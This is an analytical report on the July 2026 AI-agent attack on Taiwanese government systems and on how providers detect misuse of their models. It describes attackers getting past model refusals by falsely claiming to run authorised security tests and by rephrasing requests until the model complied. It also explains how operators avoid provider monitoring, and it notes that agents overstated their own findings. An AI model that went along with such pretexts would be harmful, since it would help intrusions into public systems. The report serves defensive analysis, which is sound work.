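# Open-weight models and the July 2026 AI attack on Taiwan's government

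## The July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government

In early July 2026, hackers used a team of AI agents to attack Taiwanese government computer systems. Dream, an Israeli security company that had found the attackers' working files, published an account of the attack on 12 August without naming the victim. The next day, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) confirmed that hackers working with AI agents had attacked government agencies in July. Dream reported that the agents got into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records in four days.

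The two freely available components that Dream identified, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, are not models, and the reports on Dream's findings do not name the model they used. Many reports still tied the case to open AI models, which anyone can download and run. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, for example, attributes the attack to hackers using "open-source artificial intelligence models".

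### Models, frameworks and agents

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers use the model by sending requests to the developer's computers through an interface called an API. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. Journalists often call such models "open source", a term that properly applies to program code. This is especially confusing in the Taiwan case because both agent programs really are open source.

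Someone who self-hosts a model runs it on machines they control, so no outside company sees the requests. Many users of open-weight models instead pay a hosting company, which runs the model and sells access through an API, much as the developer of a closed model would. Both kinds of company are providers, and they can monitor accounts and place safeguards around the model. So even when a model is open-weight, a provider may have been able to monitor its use.

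A model takes in text and produces text. An agent framework is software that turns this output into action. It passes the model's instructions to other programs, feeds back the results, keeps notes and prompts the model for the next step until the model reaches its goal or someone stops it. A model pursuing a goal inside such a framework is an agent. The framework contains no model of its own. *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week project in which 20 researchers tried to make six AI agents misbehave, used OpenClaw to connect a model of the user's choice to lasting memory, tools, scheduling and messaging. Investigators can sometimes name both the framework and the model. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, describes an operator who ran the Hermes framework mainly with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the Taiwan case, the published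 accounts name only the frameworks. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, Dream said that the attackers had built their system from public AI models and open-source agent software, but "public" could describe an open-weight model or a closed one that anyone can pay to use.

It is easy to confuse a model with the framework that calls it, or with the agents it drives. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* called OpenClaw a "self-hosted" assistant. That is true of the framework, which runs on the user's own machine, but the model may run on the same machine or in a company's data centre on another continent. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* said that eight AI models had assembled the hacking tool, but Dream had reported up to eight agents working at once. One model can drive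 all eight agents, with the framework giving each its own task and history.

### Four days in July

*The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an analysis by the security software company Tenable, dates the operation to 1–4 July and divides it into 12 waves. It began at a single government web portal. Like most such sites, the portal sends every visitor's browser the code and sign-in information it needs to work. The AI agents used this material to work out which other systems shared the same sign-in arrangements, and mapped 21 connected government systems. Cardiet (2026), in *Five AI attacks. The same three blind spots*, observes that the agents had not broken anything at this stage, and that a human security tester does the same in the first hour of a job. It was new for a program to do this, rank what it had found and move on unprompted.

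In each wave the framework ran up to eight agents in parallel, and according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, each had its own target or technique. The agents exploited familiar weaknesses, including predictable passwords, and used no previously unknown software flaw. The 85 accounts belonged to an office portal of little value in itself, but they were valuable because of single sign-on, which lets a person log in once and then use several systems. Cardiet reports that 84 of the accounts gave access to an internal system, and from there to internal dashboards and personnel data. The agents took at least 2,564 personnel records. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, places the theft at the justice ministry. Lagonsin reports that the attackers also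 secured lasting access to one government web application.

The operation then spread to a nuclear safety agency, a government email system, companies that supply the government with technology, and at least seven energy companies. How far it got with them is less clear than most coverage suggests. Lagonsin writes that the campaign "moved into" connected organisations, and Tenable writes that it expanded to "reach" them. But CyberScoop quotes Dream as saying that the attacker was "scanning them all in parallel" for misconfigurations and exploitable flaws, and AsiaOne also reports that the agents scanned the nuclear agency. Scanning a system means looking for a way in, and Dream's quoted wording doesn't show that the agents found one at the nuclear agency or any of the energy companies.

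### How the case became known, and who confirmed what

Dream's evidence is a 160-megabyte archive of 1,395 files that it found online and describes as the agents' complete workspace. Such finds have become common. The security firm Unit 42 discovered a different operator in July after a misconfigured copy of Hermes exposed its contents, and the Central Asian operation that Antoniuk describes was discovered through an exposed server. Agent frameworks keep detailed logs, so an operator who leaves a server open exposes plans and results as well as tools. Because these discoveries depend on operators' mistakes, the public record over-represents careless attackers.

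Dream notified the affected bodies through national computer emergency response channels, then published its findings on 12 August. The Financial Times reported the story first. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Dream would not name the government, citing company policy, but a person familiar with the matter said it was Taiwan. MODA at first confirmed nothing specific and said only that incidents involving government agencies follow established procedures. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters.

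MODA issued its statement the next day. According to AsiaOne and 謝 (2026), in *境外駭客發動AI Agent攻擊政府機關 數發部啟動應變聯防* for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, the ministry said its monitoring units had detected an abnormal attack on government agencies in July, with clear signs of an overseas source, and that the hackers had combined their own operations with AI agents such as OpenClaw. The ministry also said it had finished investigating the sources, methods and extent of the attack, and that the affected units had dealt with the consequences. In March, its cybersecurity administration, 資安署 (2026), had warned that OpenClaw's extensive system privileges and round-the-clock operation could make it a way into the networks of people who installed it.

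In these accounts, the ministry names no agency and gives no number of systems, accounts or records. Tenable nonetheless lists the 21 systems, the 85 accounts and the stolen records as confirmed by MODA, although the figures come from Dream. Cardiet notes that the counts originate in reports the attack framework generated about its own activity, and that Dream independently checked only the rate at which the accounts opened the internal system. Software of this kind can report successes that did not happen. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, describes an earlier espionage campaign built around Anthropic's model Claude as error-prone and only sometimes successful. In the Taiwan framework, separate agents rechecked findings, which should have removed some errors, but those agents were part of the same system.

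Dream's statements differ on whether there was a breach at all. Its post describes "confirmed, real-world compromises against state infrastructure", but Cardiet reports that a Dream spokesperson told the trade publication CSO Online that the research had found no evidence of a confirmed breach of the entity's systems. Perhaps the spokesperson meant that Dream had read the attackers' files but had never inspected the victim's machines. That would reconcile the two statements, but it is a guess. MODA's references to affected units and the extent of the impact imply that the attack had some effect, but do not confirm that anyone stole 2,564 records.

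Dream also has a commercial interest in the findings. According to Lagonsin, Shalev Hulio, Sebastian Kurz and Gil Dolev founded the company in 2023, and it employs about 350 people and works with governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Amir Becker, its chief business and strategy officer, concluded from the attack that governments are not ready for autonomous AI, which is also an argument for buying Dream's products. Dream has used the same research blog to compare its offering with a security product from Anthropic. This commercial interest does not make the findings false, and MODA's statement supports them on the target, the month and the use of OpenClaw. It is unclear how independent that support is, because Dream's notification may have reached Taiwanese investigators before they finished their work.

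It is also unclear exactly when Taiwan detected the attack, because MODA dated the detection only to "July". Dream's files cover 1–4 July. Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security began sending out alerts on 20 July, according to both MODA's statement and Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The monitoring units could have noticed the intrusion at any point in the sixteen days between the last recorded wave and the first alert, or even while it was under way. The date Dream's warning arrived is not public either. Even if Taiwan's defenders did see the agents at work, nothing in the ministry's reported statement suggests that they cut the operation short.

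### Who was behind it

Most of the evidence about the operator comes from the Chinese scripts in the archive. Dream found that the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which narrows down the victim because government systems in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use that script. It also found that internal communications were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, which points to an operator comfortable with the mainland's written language. Tenable adds that the sequence of targets, from a government portal to nuclear safety and then energy, fits what Chinese intelligence has sought from Taiwan before. Experts consulted for Liu's CNN report, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, saw a high probability that the instigator, "whether public or private", had links to China.

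The use of Simplified characters does not prove a link to China, because Singapore uses them too and anyone who wanted to throw suspicion on China could write in them. Tenable's analysts considered a state operation, a contractor close to the state, and a false flag. They judged a contractor or a "patriotic hacker" most likely, with state sponsorship close behind. Their reasoning rests on an archive that only Dream has analysed in public, and no other company has corroborated a link to a Chinese state body. Dream has not tied the campaign to any state or named group, and MODA did not mention China. OODA Loop's *China Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* asserts a link in its title, although its text says that Dream did not attribute the attack to anyone in particular.

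A later case shows why language and choice of target are weak grounds for attributing an attack to a government. *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, by the security firm VULONE, describes a single operator who ran 66 agent-driven operations in September and October 2026, 48 of which gained some level of access. The targets included Taiwan's legislature and systems linked to its justice ministry, and some of the operator's scripts had comments in Simplified Chinese. VULONE, which obtained the operator's files, judged that this person was after money and found no evidence of state sponsorship. These operations were separate from the July attack and are not direct evidence of who carried it out. But an investigator who knew only about the Chinese comments and the Taiwanese targets could have mistaken the operations for the work of a state.

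Investigators would normally try to identify an attacker by the quirks of code and infrastructure that recur across its operations. AI is making this evidence less reliable in two ways. Uren discusses a group that appears to have had AI write the same malicious program in two programming languages, which makes one author's work look like the work of two. Tenable's comparison of the Taiwan operator with two unrelated attackers illustrates the opposite problem, that people who start from the same free tools end up working alike. A resemblance between the July attack and a known group's methods would therefore be weaker evidence of who was responsible than it once was.

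### How autonomous it was

Liu reported that experts believed this was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies, and quoted Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, saying something similar. Paganini and SecureWorld also wrote "fully autonomous". Dream wrote "near-autonomous" in its post, a qualifier that most coverage dropped, as Cardiet complains. MODA called the attack a hybrid. In the Reuters translation, the hackers combined "manual operations" with attacks assisted by AI agents; in CNN's, they combined "conventional operations" with AI agents. The Chinese text in 謝's report says only that "hacker operation" (駭客操作) was combined with OpenClaw, without specifying how much each contributed. Dream describes the agents as central, while MODA attributes more of the work to the hackers. Neither has published enough for outsiders to measure how much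 of the attack was automated.

The decisions people made are clearer. Somebody had to choose whom to attack, set an objective and give the order, Cris Thomas, a researcher at the code security company Semgrep, told Reuters. Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, says in Tenable's analysis that people also assembled the framework and reportedly persuaded the underlying model that the operation was an authorised security test. CyberScoop and Paganini also attribute that deception to the hackers, but Tenable elsewhere attributes it to the agents themselves. According to Dream, someone had to fit the system to its task, tune how the agents coordinated and refine their decision-making logic, which took more than "just" running a model. Every component is publicly available, as Becker points out, and free components lower the cost of such an attack, but by Dream's account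 a skilled person still had to make them work together.

Once the system was running, the agents chose the tactics without needing a person to approve each step. The framework ranked 14 possible attack routes, estimated each one's chance of success, revised the estimates as results came in, and moved effort to the routes that looked best. Dream calls this method Bayesian. In what the framework labelled "Learning Cycles", it searched vulnerability databases, code repositories and published security research for methods that suited the systems it was targeting. When one route failed, another agent looked for a new approach. Other agents tested reported findings and discarded false ones.

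In Dream's clearest example of independent choice, an agent followed a link in the portal's code to public documentation for the national sign-on system, downloaded sample software from there and reviewed it for flaws. Dream regards this as a fully autonomous decision. The review produced no confirmed way in, so the agent's initiative in this case contributed nothing to the successful break-ins, which came through weaknesses that standard testing would have found.

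The more important question is who decided to go beyond the original targets, and the record is ambiguous. Tenable writes that the agents chose when to expand into new sectors. Dream writes that "the attacker" expanded the operation, which could mean a person, the software or both. If the agents added the nuclear agency and the energy companies to the list, they chose some of the victims; otherwise, people chose all of them. On the evidence so far, "near-autonomous" is the better term, because people picked the government and the aim, and the agents worked out how to pursue it.

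Cardiet compares five intrusions and finds that the two in which nobody directed the individual steps were the slowest. The Taiwan attack took about four days. The other, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test with weakened safeguards, took four and a half. An attack in which a person set the objectives and agents carried them out took under ten hours, and one that a person carried out with help from models reached its first goal in eight minutes. The intrusions had different tasks and targets, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of autonomy. Becker instead compares the four days with the months he estimates a sophisticated team would once have needed to attack national infrastructure. His estimate is not based on a comparable human operation.

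The claim that this was the first such attack on a government also needs narrowing. Trey Ford, whom Tenable quotes, prefers to call the attack "the first one we've heard about". Trend Micro, a security company, describes a group that compromised six government bodies in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, with an AI agent supporting it from first entry onwards. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, a report from the security firm Hunt.io, describes an intrusion that Hermes largely carried out. Hunt.io's researchers found it between 9 and 13 July, within days of the Taiwan operation. The Taiwan case may differ in how independently Dream says the agents acted, but the only published evidence of that independence is Dream's reading of the archive.

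## Two open-source agent programs and an unidentified model

Most people who install Hermes Agent or OpenClaw want a general assistant that can write code, answer messages and run errands online. Tom's Hardware's August 2026 report on the attack describes both as free downloads that let language models carry out multi-step tasks. The AI company Nous Research makes Hermes Agent. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models through a single account, describes it as an open-source agent that remembers earlier sessions and takes instructions through more than 20 messaging services. Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, which is also open source. *Incident 1646*, the entry on the Taiwan attack in the public AI Incident Database, lists Steinberger and Nous Research among the developers of the technology involved.

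Hermes carries the MIT licence, according to the blog post *Hermes Agent Review 2026* (2026). That licence lets anyone use, copy, change or sell a program for any purpose, as long as they keep the copyright notice. The makers of such a program cannot recall a downloaded copy and have no particular reason to know who is running it. Nous Research also sells model access to Hermes users through an optional subscription service, Nous Portal. The company might have seen the Taiwan operator's requests if the operator had used that service, but nothing published suggests that the operator did.

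### How the programs work

Hermes works in a loop, which *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* describes step by step. When a user asks for a summary of the day's news about rail strikes, for example, Hermes assembles a prompt from the request, its standing instructions, any relevant notes from earlier sessions and a list of available tools, such as web search. It sends the prompt to a model, which returns text containing either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a search, Hermes runs it, adds the results to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This continues until the model produces an answer.

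A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the agent framework has to resend the history of the task each time. Whoever runs the model therefore receives an account of the work, including the goal, the tools and the result of the last step. In an attack, that account would normally include the names of the targets and some of what the agents found there. An investigator could look for it on the machine that ran the framework or the one that ran the model. Dream's archive came from the framework's side.

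Both programs use "skills", text files that explain how to do a particular job with the tools available. OpenClaw's users have built a very large shared library of them. Hermes can write its own skill after a task that takes five or more tool calls, then save it and add it to later prompts. This does not change the model's weights, although *Hermes Agent Review 2026* likens it to training.

A framework could in principle refuse to run harmful commands, but Hermes has no safety layer of its own, according to Unit 42, a security firm that examined a different Hermes user's exposed server. Any refusal therefore has to come from the model or the company running the model. Unit 42 also reports that Hermes comes with an optional module for getting past a model's safeguards. The reports on the Taiwan case do not mention that module.

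### Which models the programs accept

Neither program works until its user connects it to a model. Hermes requires at least one provider, according to *LLM and Model Providers* in Nous Research's documentation. The choices include Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, and software that runs an open-weight model on the user's own machine. OpenClaw's documentation lists dozens of services, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, several hosting companies, and a way to run DeepSeek V4 locally.

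Running both the agent program and the model at home is no longer unusual. NVIDIA's *Chat from the terminal against local vLLM* explains how to run Hermes on a desktop computer with an open-weight Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* does the same for OpenClaw and recommends smaller models for people with an ordinary gaming graphics card. In both cases the local model accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so switching between a local model and one in a data centre mostly means changing an address and a model name in the agent program's settings.

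Users have had reason to switch models. In March 2026 Anthropic began limiting how subscribers to two of its plans could use Claude in open agent platforms. In response, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) offered those subscribers two ways to keep their agents running. They could use an open-weight model from a hosting company, which it called the faster option, or run one on their own hardware, which it recommended for privacy and control. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models and sells access to them, so it had an interest in the switch. But the episode shows that the framework isn't tied to a particular model, since people kept the same assistant and replaced the model behind it.

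The presence of Hermes and OpenClaw in the attackers' files therefore does almost nothing to identify the model. The operator may also have used more than one, since Hermes can send some requests to one model and others to another, or fall back on a second model when the first fails. SecureWorld and Lagonsin both refer to the "models" underlying the attack, though the plural may be loose wording.

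### What the operator added

According to Tenable, the operator combined the two projects and added decision-making software that could coordinate up to eight sub-agents, each a separate run of the same loop. The reports do not explain which program did what.

SecureWorld gives the fullest account of how the system ranked its possible routes. One part of the software gave each finding a confidence rating based on evidence such as a scanner's report or a manual check. Another part scored whole routes, each a sequence of steps towards some goal. According to SecureWorld, it multiplied the share of steps already confirmed by the probability that something would block the route altogether. That would give riskier routes higher scores, so the system presumably used the probability that nothing would block the route. On that reading, a four-step route with three steps confirmed and a 10% chance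 of a blocker scores 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A route with half its steps confirmed and no chance of a blocker scores 0.5, so the agents would work on the four-step route first.

Dream calls the method "Bayesian", which refers to the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The rating of individual findings may have worked that way. But SecureWorld describes the route score as the share of steps confirmed so far, which is a rule of thumb and not the probability that the remaining steps will work. It may still have been a good way to decide which routes the eight agents should work on.

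The evidence that the scores were accurate is weak. The system gave its most productive route a 99 per cent chance of success, and 84 of the 85 accounts (98.8 per cent) then gave access to the internal system. SecureWorld treats the match as validation, but all the accounts went through the same link between the same systems. Once the link had accepted a few of them, it was likely to accept nearly all the rest, so the result is closer to one correct forecast than to 84. A proper test would compare the scores of all the routes the system ranked with what happened on each.

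The "Learning Cycles" fed what the agents had read into the next wave of attacks. They are described as searching and reading, although their name, like that of Hermes's "skills", suggests training. When an attack failed in the case Unit 42 examined, Hermes and its model searched for other published vulnerabilities without any further instruction that Unit 42 could find. Some of this ability may therefore have come with the software, and the Taiwan operator may just have put it on a schedule.

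SecureWorld reports that the system's checks on its own findings removed seven false positives, including an apparent database flaw that turned out to be a mail server timing out. The logs record six rounds of "independent" verification. If the same model did the checking, the rounds were not very independent, because a model that misreads an error message once may well misread it again. The agents' checks also did not resolve a contradiction in Dream's report. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, quoted by TechRadar, points out that according to the report's summary the attackers installed backdoors, but according to its detailed account a sign-in check blocked the hidden access tool.

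These additions are the basis for Dream's remark that such a system takes more work than "just" running a model. In CyberScoop's quotation, Dream includes "fine-tuning of decision logic" in that work. Its examples are the ranking of routes, the self-correction and the research cycles, which all belong to the framework, and an operator could build them without access to a model's weights. The phrase therefore doesn't show that the operator had the weights, although "fine-tuning" in machine learning usually means training a model further, which changes its weights.

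Matt Hartman of Merlin Group, quoted in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, sees the economics as the important thing because the operators used public frameworks instead of the custom tools associated with state hackers. Those frameworks did save a great deal of work, but the next attacker would still have to write the decision-making software unless a copy is already circulating. Dream found the archive online, and if the archive includes that software, anyone else who found it could have taken a copy.

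### How open-source agents became open-source models

The early reports were carefully worded. The Financial Times referred to "publicly available AI tools" and "open-source AI agents" in its opening lines, which OODA Loop's *China-linked hackers hit Taiwan in unprecedented ‘autonomous’ AI cyber attack* reproduces. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the newspaper's report the same day, wrote of open-source frameworks. It added that the researchers could not determine which model powered the agents, and Slashdot's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI To Run First-Ever 'Autonomous' Cyberattack On Taiwan* reprints that passage. Paganini also distinguished the frameworks from "the underlying AI model".

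Other reports confuse models with agent frameworks, and some contradict themselves. CyberScoop's first sentence says the hackers used open-source models, but the article later correctly identifies Hermes and OpenClaw as frameworks. SecureWorld introduces "two open-source agent platforms" but later describes systems built entirely on "freely available open-source models and harnesses" (a harness is another word for a framework). TechRadar's headline calls the attack "fully open source", and its article mentions both eight open-source models and two open-source agents.

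Dream's own announcement may have contributed to the confusion. Someone summarizing in a hurry could easily confuse the "public AI models" and "open-source agent software" in Lagonsin's paraphrase. None of the articles that mention open-source models names one or gives a reason to think the attackers used one.

Hogue-Spears noted in TechRadar's article that Dream's report does not identify the model, and advised security managers to ask which model ran the operation before acting on any report of an AI attack. There was still no answer six weeks later, at the end of September, when *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) described two open-source frameworks and a model that Dream could not identify. The AI Incident Database names the frameworks' makers but lists the developers of language models only as a general category.

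The evidence does not establish that the attackers had downloaded the weights or that no company could have seen what they were doing. Readers who treat the use of "open-source models" as established are likely to conclude both.

### Three ways the operator could have reached a model

The frameworks allow three arrangements. In all of them, the framework keeps logs on the operator's side, which is how Dream got them. The table shows who else would have had a record of the operation and who could have interrupted it.

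| Arrangement | Who else would hold logs | Who could cut off access | What the operator could do next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model through an API | The developer, or a cloud company that sells access to the model, with account and payment details | The developer or the cloud company | Open another account, go through a reseller or switch models |
| Open-weight model through a hosting company | The hosting company; the model's developer only if it is also the host | The hosting company | Take the same model to another host, or download it |
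| Self-hosted open-weight model | Nobody, as far as the requests are concerned; a company renting out the server would have billing and connection records | Nobody could withdraw the model, but a company renting out the server could shut it down | Start again on another machine with a copy of the weights |

A provider may hold logs without reading them, and providers differ in how long they keep requests. An operator can also give false details when opening an account.

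Intermediaries complicate the first two rows. Someone who buys access through a gateway such as OpenRouter has an account with the gateway, and the company running the model may see only the gateway's traffic. The operator Unit 42 studied sent requests for Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools through a third-party proxy, which made them harder to trace. The same person connected directly to DeepSeek's own API, so DeepSeek received those requests, although its weights are public and the operator could have avoided the company altogether.

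The operator could also have mixed the arrangements, for instance by planning with a closed model and switching to a self-hosted one for any step the closed model refused. Each company would then have seen only part of the operation.

### What the evidence says about each

Dream found that the model had safeguards, and that the operators got past them by falsely presenting the intrusion as an authorised security test. This does not show that the model was closed. Operators who held the weights could have altered the model, but they might still have chosen to lie, because open-weight models usually come with safeguards too and lying is much less work than retraining. The lie's success does not show that the model was open-weight with weak safeguards either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says it has foiled the first-ever AI-orchestrated cyber attack* describes attackers using a similar pretence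 on Claude, a closed model, in 2025. SecureWorld adds that the models in the Taiwan case at first refused some steps. At most, this evidence shows that the operator did not begin with a model that had already lost all its safeguards, so all three arrangements remain possible.

An operator's language is a poor guide to the model. The operator Unit 42 examined wrote Chinese but had set up tools for Claude and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic attributed the 2025 campaign, which relied on Claude, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Taiwan operator's apparent use of Chinese still suggests a Chinese model to many readers, and many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight. This guess has some support, because DeepSeek was the main model behind Hermes in the two other cases where investigators could name one, the Central Asian operation and the one Unit 42 examined. But two cases are a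 small sample, and both came to light because operators left a server exposed. Even if the model was DeepSeek, the operator could have used the company's API, another host or a private machine.

The size of the operation does not settle the matter either. Running eight agents at once does not necessarily require a large data centre, because one copy of a model can handle requests from several agents, and an operator can rent a powerful server by the hour. NVIDIA's instructions show that the frameworks run on a single desktop machine. The models that fit on such a machine are much smaller than the leading ones, so running a stronger model at home would have required more expensive hardware. The reports do not describe the operator's hardware.

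Dream's archive contains no identified model, but this is not evidence against self-hosting, because a self-hosting operator would have kept the model elsewhere on the machine or on another one. One of the models NVIDIA recommends has about 35 billion weights. At four bits each, they take up roughly 18 gigabytes, more than a hundred times the size of the archive.

### What would identify the model

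It is a little surprising that Dream could not name the model, given that it describes the archive as the agents' complete workspace. Hermes cannot run without a configured provider, so a settings file somewhere must have pointed to one. Lagonsin describes the archive as files "generated during the operation", which suggests that it may have held the agents' output but not their settings. The settings might also have listed only a gateway, or a label the operator had made up. Dream may know more than it published, although Tom's Hardware says the researchers could not determine the model. Hogue-Spears says only that the report does not identify it.

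In the case Unit 42 investigated, the operator's agent had exposed the machine's whole home directory, including settings, access keys and session logs. The researchers used the settings and logs to identify the model and how the agent connected to it. Similar files from the Taiwan operator would probably provide the same information. A company's address in the settings would identify the provider. An address on the operator's own machine would suggest self-hosting but would not prove it, because gateway software can run locally and pass requests on to a company's API. Session logs that recorded the model's name with each reply would be better evidence. An agent's own claim about which model it was would be much weaker evidence, since models sometimes get their own names wrong.

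An access key would reveal more, because the company that issued it could match it to an account, and from there to payments, connection records and possibly the requests themselves. If the key belonged to a gateway, the gateway's operator should be able to tell which models received the requests.

The provider's logs would be the strongest evidence, because the operator cannot delete them. They could also fill gaps in the operator's own records. Unit 42 recovered no conversations from the OpenAI coding tool on the exposed server, where the operator had restricted local storage, but OpenAI confirmed that its systems had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

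A provider might be able to find the Taiwan operation in its own records by searching the dates of the attack, which are public, for the names of the affected government systems. But Hogue-Spears notes that Dream's report includes no indicators, the network addresses and file fingerprints that let others recognise an attacker's activity. Dream may have shared such details privately with providers or Taiwanese investigators. MODA has finished its own investigation, and its published statement mentions OpenClaw but no model.

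Self-hosting would be the hardest arrangement to confirm. A single company could confirm that the operator had used its API by producing the logs. A privately run model would leave no such logs, so investigators would have to find the machine that ran it, with the weights or the software's records still on it. Otherwise, they could only infer self-hosting from the fact that no provider had come forward. That inference would be weak, particularly for Chinese providers, because according to Lee the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products.

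## What a provider can detect when its model is used for hacking

A company that runs a model receives every request an attacker sends to it, mixed with other customers' requests. Misuse detection means finding the attacker's requests early enough to act on them. Providers can do this for closed models and for open-weight models that they host, but nobody can do it for a model running on the attacker's own machine. Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which choose the cases they describe and know most about the ones they caught.

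### From logs to bans

Detection depends on what the provider records, which can include the text of requests and replies, the account's email address, payment details and network addresses, and the timing and volume of its traffic. The text is unusually informative when it comes from an agent framework, because the framework resends the history of the task with each request. Account details can be just as useful. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wanted help with phishing and scripts. At least one user had registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, and the cluster's activity overlapped with that of two hacking groups that security companies already knew about.

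Providers first screen for misuse with classifiers, which are programs trained to score text for signs of it and are often small AI models themselves. The provider can run a classifier before the model answers and block any request that scores too high. It can also run one afterwards over whole sessions or accounts and send the highest-scoring ones to its staff. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the company blocks some activities, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, in real time on its most capable models. Checking whole sessions can catch an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces, but by then the model has already answered.

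Investigators also look for other accounts run by the same people, because banning one account achieves little if its user has many more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an example unrelated to hacking. Operators affiliated with Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for Alibaba's own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such accounts so it can act against them all together.

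People then have to work out what the users were doing and which cases matter most. Anthropic ranks cases with a score from 0 to 100, which adds up ratings of the threat the user poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. Guru and colleagues explain that multiplying the ratings would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. A provider would want to catch that person before there was a victim.

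Once its investigators conclude that accounts were misused, the provider can ban them, warn victims and the authorities, tell other AI companies what to look for, and adjust its classifiers. Some cases start with a tip. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after outside researchers who follow the Wagner mercenary group told it where to look.

### How Anthropic found GTG-1002

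The best-known case began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed an espionage operation that relied on Claude. It called the attackers GTG-1002 (short for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people who misuse AI) and judged that the Chinese state sponsored them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

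The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, none of which saw the whole plan. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Each task could therefore pass for routine work, but the scale was harder to hide. At its peak the framework made thousands of requests, several per second, and Anthropic says that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. The company does not say how long the operation had been running by then.

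Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people mainly chose targets and approved the move from one stage to the next. It based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but did not explain what it was counting, so the figure is best read as a rough judgement. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Measured by time, the human share of that example could be from under 1 per cent to about 14 per cent.

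During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By its own count, a "handful" of the intrusions had succeeded, and the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. The attackers seem to have passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying. The warnings to victims mattered because banning an account cuts off an attacker's access to the model but doesn't remove them from networks they have already entered.

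The agents in the Taiwan attack worked for four days. A provider that responded as quickly as Anthropic did in 2025 might have banned some accounts during that time, but it would have finished its investigation only after the attack ended. To stop such an operation early, a provider would need to block requests automatically or ban accounts within hours.

Anthropic also had to establish which reported intrusions were real. Claude's reports often overstated its findings and sometimes included made-up ones, such as passwords that did not work. A provider's logs record the model's output, but confirming a breach usually takes evidence from the victim.

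Anthropic's report names no victims and, like Dream's, lists no technical indicators. It also gives no evidence for blaming the Chinese state. Security researchers complained about these omissions when the report came out, because they couldn't check its claims or use it to protect anyone. The complaint was reasonable, though a company may have to withhold some details to protect its customers and the victims. Anthropic's 2026 report does list network addresses and internet domains for several of the groups it describes.

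### A Claude operation that outsiders found

Around New Year 2026, another group used Claude to break into six Mexican government bodies, and the published account of its methods came from outside Anthropic. Trend Micro, which calls the group SHADOW-AETHER-040 in *Vibe Hacking*, found the group's conversations with the AI agent on a server the attackers had left exposed. A news report and a longer technical report by others described the same operation.

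In the conversations, the attackers said they were carrying out an authorised security exercise. Claude frequently refused when a request identified the target as a government body, but they kept rephrasing until it agreed. Such a sequence can suggest misuse even when each request looks acceptable, because few legitimate testers need to keep rephrasing a request until the model agrees.

The case shows that attackers using a closed model may not be stopped early, even when the provider has a monitoring team. The attackers got into six government bodies in nine days and in some cases took the data they wanted. Trend Micro does not say whether Anthropic had noticed the group, so the case does not prove that Anthropic's detection failed.

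Trend Micro also describes a group that used an AI agent against Brazilian financial organisations in 2026. The company recovered the attackers' scripts, which showed signs of an AI agent at work, but could not tell which model had written them.

### What the companies reported in 2026

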